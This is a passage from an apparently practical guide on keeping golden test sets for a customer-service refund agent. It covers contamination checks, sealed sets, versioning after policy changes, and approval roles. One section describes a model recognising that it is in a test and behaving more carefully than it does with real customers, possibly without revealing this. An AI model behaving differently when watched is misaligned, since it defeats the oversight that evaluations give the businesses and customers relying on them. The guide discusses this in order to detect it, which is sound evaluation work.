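Few teams use such methods, probably because of numbers like these. Golden sets are too small for the guarantees to mean much, and an engineer who gets only a "no" can't tell what to fix. But the shop can still use their idea of returning a decision instead of a score.

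### Looking for contamination

The simplest test is to search the prompt, the retrieval index and any fine-tuning data for text from the cases. Mitra and Mahmud looked for shared sequences of eight words and found none in 16 of 19 prompts. In the other three, the only matches were a generic mathematical phrase or an answer template. Such a search misses paraphrases. If an engineer adds "a kettle that came on 31 May can still go back on 30 June", the prompt reveals the answer to REF-014 without sharing an eight-word sequence with it. The search can also produce false positives, because the prompt is supposed to contain the refund policy.

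The shop can't search a provider's training data, but it can run a continuation test, which gives the model the first half of a case and checks whether it reproduces the rest. Rudd and colleagues also suggest checking whether the model assigns the text unusually high probability, which requires access to its log probabilities. An exact continuation of a long and unusual passage is strong evidence that the model was trained on it. Failure to continue the passage proves little, because a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it.

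To make these searches easier, the shop puts a long random marker string in every file of cases. If the string turns up in the retrieval index, or a model can complete it from the first half, the file has leaked. But somebody who copies a case usually copies only the conversation, so the shop should also search for the invented order numbers, which are harder to leave out.

Rewritten versions of the cases, or twins, can reveal leaks that a text search misses. A twin of REF-014 might have a different customer returning a $45 lamp on day 30. Some twins should also change the right answer, such as by moving the request to day 31, so that an agent that has memorised "refund" will fail. If the agent passes the originals more often than the twins, the cause may be contamination, or the twins may just be harder. Testing a model that can't have seen the originals helps distinguish these explanations,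 because it should also do worse on the twins if they are harder.

The same reasoning applies when comparing old cases with new ones. Suppose the agent passes 94% of the 200 cases the team has used for months and 86% of 200 new ones. The eight-point gap exceeds its 5.8-point margin of error, but requests may have become harder in the meantime. The team can run the launch version on both sets, because nobody tuned that version on either. If the launch version shows the same gap, the new cases are harder. If it scores about the same on both, overfitting is the more likely explanation.

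In a more unusual test, Bertran and colleagues had a fresh copy of Claude rebuild each model from a description of at most 128 tokens, without access to the reused data. The rebuilt models fell short at all 38 overfitted checkpoints and at only six of the other 64. The shop could condense a tuned prompt to its main rules and see whether the improvement remains. The short version would have to keep arbitrary rules such as the $100 limit, because an agent without them will fail whether or not the longer prompt was overfitted.

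### Development, regression and sealed sets

The shop can't keep every case secret, because engineers need examples to work with. A better solution is three sets with different rules.

| Set | Contents | Who may read it | When it runs | What the tuning team sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Past failures, pairs near the policy's limits, cases released from the sealed set | Everyone, including automatic optimisers | After any edit | Everything |
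| Regression | The 200 audited cases | Engineers, but no automatic optimisers | Before every release | Pass rates and failed transcripts |
| Sealed | 200 newer cases, sampled at random | One keeper and two reviewers | Before major releases, at most four times per case | A decision to release or block, and a quarter of the cases |

Engineers will gradually overfit the agent to the regression set because they read its failures. The set can still show that a change has broken something, but its pass rate becomes a worse estimate of how well the agent performs with customers. That estimate should come from the sealed set or from live transcripts.

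Anthropic found that evaluation works best when a dedicated team owns the infrastructure and the people who know the product contribute most of the cases. A small team may have only one person to spare for evaluation, but whoever keeps the held-out cases shouldn't also tune the agent.

Access rules should apply to software as well as people. A coding assistant that edits the prompt is tuning the agent, so it should not be able to open the folder of sealed cases. Bertran and colleagues enforced this in their main experiments by leaving the test examples out of Claude's workspace instead of telling it not to look. The shop should keep sealed cases in a separate account and keep their transcripts out of its usual logs, which might otherwise end up in the retrieval index or the next fine-tuning run.

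To limit how many times each sealed case is run, the keeper divides the sealed set at random into four blocks of 50. Each run tests the candidate and the current agent on all 200 cases. After each run, the keeper moves the oldest block to the development set, where engineers can see it, and replaces it with 50 new cases. Each case is used in at most four runs before engineers can see it.

With one trial per case, 200 sealed cases support a margin no tighter than about 6.4 points, so the sealed set is a check for large problems that the other sets missed. If an engineer sees a sealed case by accident, the keeper should replace it straight away.

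### Reading failures without giving the set away

Keeping the cases secret conflicts with the need to check the grading. Anthropic doesn't take a score at face value until someone has examined the evaluation in detail and read some transcripts. But if the engineers who tune the agent read every failure on the sealed cases, they will fix those particular failures, and the next score will be too high.

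Releasing only the failed cases and replacing them would inflate the agent's next score. Suppose the agent passes 90% of the sealed set, and the keeper swaps the 20 cases it failed for fresh ones. With the mix of reliable and unreliable cases in the shop's baseline, the unchanged agent would score about 96% on the next run, because most of the cases it struggles with have gone. Opening a random block avoids this bias because the block contains passes as well as failures. It should contain about five failures, which is often enough to see what kind of mistake the agent is making.

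The two reviewers can read the rest to check whether the grading was fair. They can tell the engineers about a general problem, such as "the agent miscounts days when a parcel arrives late", but they shouldn't pass on names, amounts or the wording of a message. Describing the problem still leaks some information from the cases, but the leak is useful because the fault affects many customers. The engineers then write their own development cases for that problem.

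Some failures are too serious to withhold from the engineers. If the agent pays an impostor in a sealed trial, they need the full transcript that day. The keeper should then replace all the sealed cases about impostors, not only the one the agent failed, for the same reason as before.

### When a model recognises a test

A secret case can still look like a test. A database with only two orders, a clock that always reads 10:00 or unusually tidy customer messages may lead the model to behave more carefully than it does with real customers. The shop can remove some of these clues by using full customer histories, varied times, the same tool descriptions as in production, and messages with real typing mistakes.

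Realistic cases make recognition less likely, but they can't rule it out. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. The shop should compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in randomly chosen live conversations of the same kind. If the agent verifies identity before 99% of refunds in tests but only 95% of live ones, the test result is too optimistic, whether or not recognition is the cause.

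## Updating, versioning and retiring cases

A golden set can stay secret and still go out of date, because businesses change their rules. Suppose the shop raises its refund limit from $100 to $150 on 1 January 2027. An agent with the old limit in its prompt hands over a $130 request on both 31 December and 1 January. It is right on the first day and wrong on the second, although its behaviour hasn't changed. (The shop's figures are again illustrative.)

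This is drift in the intended behaviour, not a regression, so the shop should change the standard first and then the agent. *CARE* (2026), which describes customer-service agents in production, defines the correct action in terms of the procedures, tools and prompt in force, so the correct action can change when they do.

### How to change the standard

1. The head of customer service approves policy version 3.3 in writing, with the date of approval and the date it takes effect.
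2. The team finds the affected cases. Every case names its policy clauses, so a search for the amount rule returns all the candidates, and the order values narrow them to 12 of the 200 sampled cases. The team also searches for "$100", because a judge model's instructions may mention the limit in a case with no link to the clause.
3. Reviewers relabel, retire or split each affected case. Here all 12 need a new label, "refund" instead of "hand over". A case splits when the new rule separates situations that the old one treated alike. If the higher limit covered only card payments, for example, a $130 case would become one case for cards and one for vouchers.
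4. The team writes new boundary cases at $150.00 and $150.01.
5. Engineers update the graders, including any copy of the policy that the judge model reads.
6. The team saves the result as a new version of the set and keeps the old version unchanged.

The $100.01 case no longer tests a boundary, but it is worth keeping for a while because an agent that still uses the old limit will fail it. Models can keep applying a rule after it has changed. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on Australian clinical rules, including a vaccine recommendation that had recently changed. When the models weren't shown the new recommendation, 25 gave the earlier one, but all 28 answered correctly when they could read it. The refund agent reads its policy in the prompt, but an old help page in its retrieval index could still give it the $100 limit.

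If the shop had a model rewrite the whole set from the new policy, it would lose many of the 188 cases that the new limit doesn't affect, and could no longer compare results on them. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) reports a similar loss when models rewrote software tests. Across 8,585 programs whose behaviour had changed, the models wrote an average of 9.7 new tests per program and discarded 8.8 valid ones.

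Before approving the change, the policy owner should see how it affects individual cases. The "decision diff" in *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) shows this by rerunning stored cases under the proposed policy and listing the actions that are newly allowed, denied or sent to a person. For example, the head of customer service might see that the list includes a $120 request for two kettles but not one for a $140 engraved mug, and confirm that both results are intended.

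### The bridging run

A bridging run scores the same agent on the old and new versions of the set. The current agent handed over 11 of the 12 affected requests and wrongly refunded the other. Under the new limit, those 11 passes become failures and the one failure becomes a pass.

| Cases | Passes with the old answers | Passes with the new answers |
|---|---|---|
| 188 unaffected | 169 | 169 |
| 12 affected | 11 | 1 |
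| All 200 | 180 (90%) | 170 (85%) |

Only the expected answers have changed, so the shop can regrade its existing transcripts. This is better than rerunning the agent, because chance alone would change about 11 results, nearly as many as the policy change does.

Regrading doesn't work if the change affects what the agent was given. Epstein found that one answer in the benchmark came from a 2017 review, although the guideline had changed in 2020. As a result, 19 of the 28 models had been marked wrong for giving the current rule. Epstein rescored the answers that models had given unaided but marked the rest as unmeasured, because in those trials the models had been shown the outdated text.

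Next, the shop gives the agent the new policy. Suppose the updated agent passes all 12 affected cases and 165 of the other 188, for a total of 177, or 88.5%. That is 1.5 points below the old score of 90% and 3.5 points above the bridging score of 85%, but neither comparison is a good test for regressions. On the 188 cases whose answers didn't change, the agent passed four fewer than before. A drop that small could easily be chance, but a larger one would be worth checking.

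The shop's report could read: "Set 2.0 replaced set 1.6 on 1 January because the refund limit rose. Before its update, the agent scored 90% on set 1.6 and 85% on set 2.0. The updated agent scores 88.5% on set 2.0." A chart should have a gap at that date, with the 90% and 85% scores beside it.

The behavioural baseline has no such gap, because the old agent's behaviour has not changed. Handovers should fall once the updated agent goes live. The team should write down this expectation before the release, so that nobody mistakes the fall for a fault, and record a new baseline afterwards.

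Correcting a test set can shift scores by several points even when the model has not changed. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) corrected faults in a public benchmark of 690 office tasks and scored GPT-4 on both versions. GPT-4 got 49% on the old version and 57% on the new one. The corrections changed the wording or answers of only 8% of tasks, though changes to grading affected some others. Anyone who compared a 2024 score directly with a 2026 score would mistake those eight points for an improvement in the models.

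*Maat* (2026), which tests a system for supervising groups of agents, reports a revision well by keeping the original figures beside the corrected ones. On one set of financial tasks, the improvement in correctness was first published as 26.5% and later corrected to 29.1%. The corrected figure falls to −15.9% if every unexplained halt counts as a failure, which shows how much the result depends on the scoring.

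### Why one correction doesn't fit every agent

The shop can't subtract five points from all its old scores. Another version of the agent that ignores the refund limit would fail all 12 affected cases under the old policy and pass 170 of the others, for a score of 85%. Under the new policy it would pass 182 cases and score 91%. The change lowers the current agent's score by five points and raises this one's by six, which reverses their ranking.

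METR (2026), a research organisation, revised the tasks behind its "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete half the time. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) compared the old and new figures for seven models and found that a model with twice the old time horizon of another had about 2.3 times its new one. Seven models are too few to establish this relationship reliably. By the paper's estimate, detecting a 10% departure from a constant shift would take 23 to 31 models.

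Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, recommend running several common agents on both versions of the set. If the agents' scores shift by about the same amount and their order is stable, maintainers can present the results as one linked series. Otherwise, the two versions need separate series. This proposal is reasoned but untested, and the shop has only a few old agents to compare. It should run at least the current and launch agents on both versions, because the limit on total loss since launch depends on the launch agent, and then keep the two series separate.

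Old agents can also become unavailable. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available, but it had run two older ones on the new tasks before they were withdrawn. The shop can regrade saved transcripts without the old agent, but if a revision changes the starting situations, it needs to run the old agent again.

### Version numbers

Readers should be able to tell from a version number whether they can compare two scores. The shop could raise the first number when old scores stop being comparable and the second when it only adds cases.

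| Change | Example | New version |
|---|---|---|
| A separate group of new cases | Gift card refunds | 2.0 to 2.1 |
| An expected answer or criterion | The $150 limit | 1.6 to 2.0 |
| The starting database or simulated user | Dana now knows her order number | 2.1 to 3.0 |
| A grader | A new judge model | 3.0 to 4.0 |
| Cases removed or moved to another suite | A discontinued product | 4.0 to 5.0 |

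After adding cases, the team compares old and new scores only on the cases that both versions share. *EvEMTBench* (2026), a benchmark for power-grid protection, similarly requires a new version when labels, metrics or data splits change, while additions can leave existing results valid. It also keeps the old version number on any part that a revision doesn't affect. If the shop does the same, it won't have to restart its exchange results when the refund limit changes.

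A golden set should get a new version when its grader changes, even if every case stays the same. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a judge from a different model family ranked agents in the same order but scored them about 11.5 points higher. With that judge, a fixed release threshold of 85% would be much easier to meet.

The team should never edit a released version. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, publishes each correction as a new release that lists the exact tasks, code and system images. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) records which version of the scoring rules produced each result and never pools results from different versions. Software defaults can cause a team to switch versions unintentionally. In Langfuse, a monitoring tool, experiments use the latest cases unless the user specifies a version, according to the company's guide *Golden dataset evaluation*.

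### Practice that departs from the policy

Suppose reviewers notice that staff often refund regular customers on day 33, after the refund window has closed. Labelling these refunds correct would change the policy without asking anyone, while labelling them all wrong may make the agent stricter than the business wants. The head of customer service can extend the window, tell staff to stop, or let staff make exceptions and have the agent hand these requests to them. Until then, the shop should leave the cases out of the pass rate and report how many are awaiting a decision.

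Where τ-bench's answers contradicted its policy, Cuadron and colleagues corrected the answers. *PolicyBank* (2026) instead treats the answers as what the business wants and the written policy as flawed, and tests whether agents can learn where the two differ. Either approach is fine in an experiment, but in a real business only the policy owner knows whether the answer or the policy is right.

Departments can disagree too. If finance wants to keep the $100 limit for electronics and customer service doesn't, writing some cases each way would produce a set that no agent could pass. It is simpler to give each clause one owner, consult the other departments, and keep the old rule until somebody with authority over both departments decides. This advice comes from ordinary management experience, not research.

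### Promotions and old terms

A temporary promotion should add cases without changing the permanent ones. For example, the shop might extend its refund window to 60 days for requests made between 1 December and 31 January. The permanent cases have clocks fixed in June, so they still test the 30-day rule, as long as the agent's policy includes the promotion's dates. The promotion gets its own cases, which have clocks set in December and an expiry date. One case should be set on 1 February, to check that the agent has stopped offering the longer window.

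The same fixed clocks cause trouble after a permanent change. If the agent's policy said "$150 from 1 January 2027", a correct agent would still apply the old $100 limit in a case set in June 2026, so the case wouldn't test the new limit. The shop can avoid this by giving the agent only the current rule. But if customers keep their old terms, the agent needs both rules and their dates, and the team must move the clock and every other date in some test cases forward by the same number of days.

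If the shop shortens its refund window to 14 days for orders placed from 1 March but keeps 30 days for earlier orders, a refund request on day 20 has two right answers, depending on the order date. Each affected case therefore becomes two, and the one with the old terms can be retired once the last 30-day window has closed. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues store both the policy version and the time of each decision, so they can replay an old request under the rules that applied to it. They also distinguish the date a rule becomes known from the date it takes effect, so that an agent isn't marked wrong for not following a rule that has been announced but isn't yet in force.

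### Who may change the standard

The current agent refunds a kettle on day 45 in nine trials out of ten. An engineer could raise its score by relabelling that case as a correct refund. Relabelling might be good for business if customers who get late refunds buy more, but it amounts to proposing a change in policy. The head of customer service should judge that proposal by its cost and its effect on customers, not by its effect on the score.

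Copying current behaviour into tests can make mistakes permanent. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) had language models write tests for faulty software changes. The tests enforced between 8.4% and 16.9% of the faults, so a later repair would have looked like a regression. People can do the same when they approve an agent's answers as the new reference without checking them against the policy.

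Thresholds need protection as well. Epstein raised the accuracy a model would need from 90% to 95% after seeing results, reasoning that one error in ten is too many in medicine. The paper discloses this, and the leading model's result was inconclusive under either threshold. The shop may have good reasons to change a threshold too, but it should apply the new one only to later releases.

The person responsible for the agent's score should therefore not approve changes to the standard. Zhou recommends separate roles for designing, running and reviewing tests. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's approach for banks, the business owner scores an agent's potential harm and a chief risk officer countersigns the score. The shop could divide the work like this.

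| Decision | Who proposes it | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent should do | Anyone | Head of customer service, with finance if money is involved |
| Expected answer in a case | Two reviewers | Head of customer service or a deputy |
| Repair to a grader | Engineer | Keeper of the golden set |
| Release threshold | Keeper of the golden set | Head of customer service, before any results |
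| Prompt, tools and model | Engineer | Engineering lead, who answers for the score |

If the head of customer service has a bonus that depends on the agent's score, somebody else should approve the labels.

Access rules should match this table. In Anthropic's sample setup for a coding agent, the team that owns a change to the agent's configuration approves it, provided the tests pass. But the tests sit in the same repository, so one proposed change could alter both the agent and the tests. The shop can guard against this by requiring the policy owner's approval for any edit to the folder of cases.

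A simple check for bias in label changes is to count how many raise the agent's score and how many lower it. The new refund limit turned 11 passes into failures and one failure into a pass, so those changes show little sign of favouring the agent. If 12 corrections in a row all raised the score, someone should review them, though they may be legitimate, for example if they came from an audit that covered only failures.

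### Promoting and retiring cases

Anthropic advises moving capability cases to the regression suite once the agent passes them reliably, but doesn't specify how many passes are enough. If the agent passes a case in all 60 of 60 independent trials, the shop can be 95% confident that its true pass rate is at least 95% (0.95^60 is just under 5%). At three trials a night, that takes 20 nights. If a case starts failing again after the move, the shop should investigate it rather than quietly return it to the capability suite.

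Promoting cases can change the capability score even when the agent stays the same. If the agent passes 10 of 20 capability cases and the shop promotes four of those 10, the pass rate drops from 50% to 37.5%. The capability suite also needs new, harder cases, or it will stop showing improvement. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code review company that was unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 until it replaced its short coding tests with longer, more complex ones.

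Langfuse recommends keeping cases that the agent always passes, because they show that the behaviour still works. At 4 cents a trial and three trials a night, running one case costs about $44 a year. The staff time to review it probably costs more. The shop can run low-severity cases weekly and keep critical ones, such as identity checks, in every run. If two handwritten cases test the same thing and catch the same planted faults, the shop can retire one of them.

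Langfuse suggests keeping only the hardest one or two of a group of near-duplicates, which suits a set of known failures. The team should not prune the random sample this way. Twenty similar questions about late parcels may mean that many customers ask about them, and removing the easy ones would make the pass rate too low.

Legitimate reasons to retire a case include a discontinued product, a new policy that makes the case meaningless, and a fault that nobody can repair. Langfuse advises archiving such cases instead of deleting them, so old results still make sense. If the retired case came from the random sample, the shop should draw a replacement from recent traffic.

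### A maintenance calendar

| When | Task | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Every night | Run the fixed cases; compare the policy text quoted in each case with the current policy | Automatic, with alerts to the keeper |
| After an incident | Write a permanent case | The team responsible for the incident |
| Every month | Ask about coming policy changes; list cases that expire in the next 60 days | Keeper and policy owner |
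| Every quarter | Review cases more than six months old; promote and retire cases; count label changes by direction | Two reviewers and the keeper |
| Before a model is withdrawn | Finish any bridging runs that need it | Engineers |

The nightly comparison copies Epstein's method. Each question in AusClinBench includes its source, a word-for-word quotation, the date of access and the date the rule took effect. Software checks that the quotation is still in the source. This catches edits to a document, but not a new document that replaces it, so the monthly conversation is still necessary.

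Langfuse suggests the quarterly review of cases over six months old, and the rule about incidents comes from Anthropic's training material. Neither company presents evidence that these arrangements work better than others. A shop that changes its policy every month should review cases more often, while one with stable rules may find little to correct. Anthropic suggests tracking how long an incident takes to become a permanent case, and comparing the regressions that tests catch with those that reach production. Both measures would help the shop adjust its review schedule.

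### Records for an auditor

An auditor needs to reconstruct why the shop released a particular version of the agent. For each release, the shop should keep:

- the policy version, with its approval and effective dates;
- the version of the golden set and graders, and the agent's full configuration record;
- every transcript and score, including failed and abandoned runs;
- the threshold, the date somebody set it, and the name of the person who approved the release;
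- all label changes since the previous release, with the old label, the reason and the approver;
- bridging results, and a list of retired cases with reasons.

*Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) reports that IBM Research had to show versioned policies in its certification audit for ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI systems. Narayanan and Nagaraj recommend a log that nobody can alter unnoticed and that reviewers can read without going through the business team. They give seven years as a typical retention period in banking. The shop should ask its lawyers how long to keep its records, especially live transcripts, which contain customers' personal data.

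The shop can test its records by picking a release from last year and asking someone who didn't work on it to recalculate the score and explain the decision. If that person has to ask an engineer which version of the refund policy was in force, the records are incomplete.
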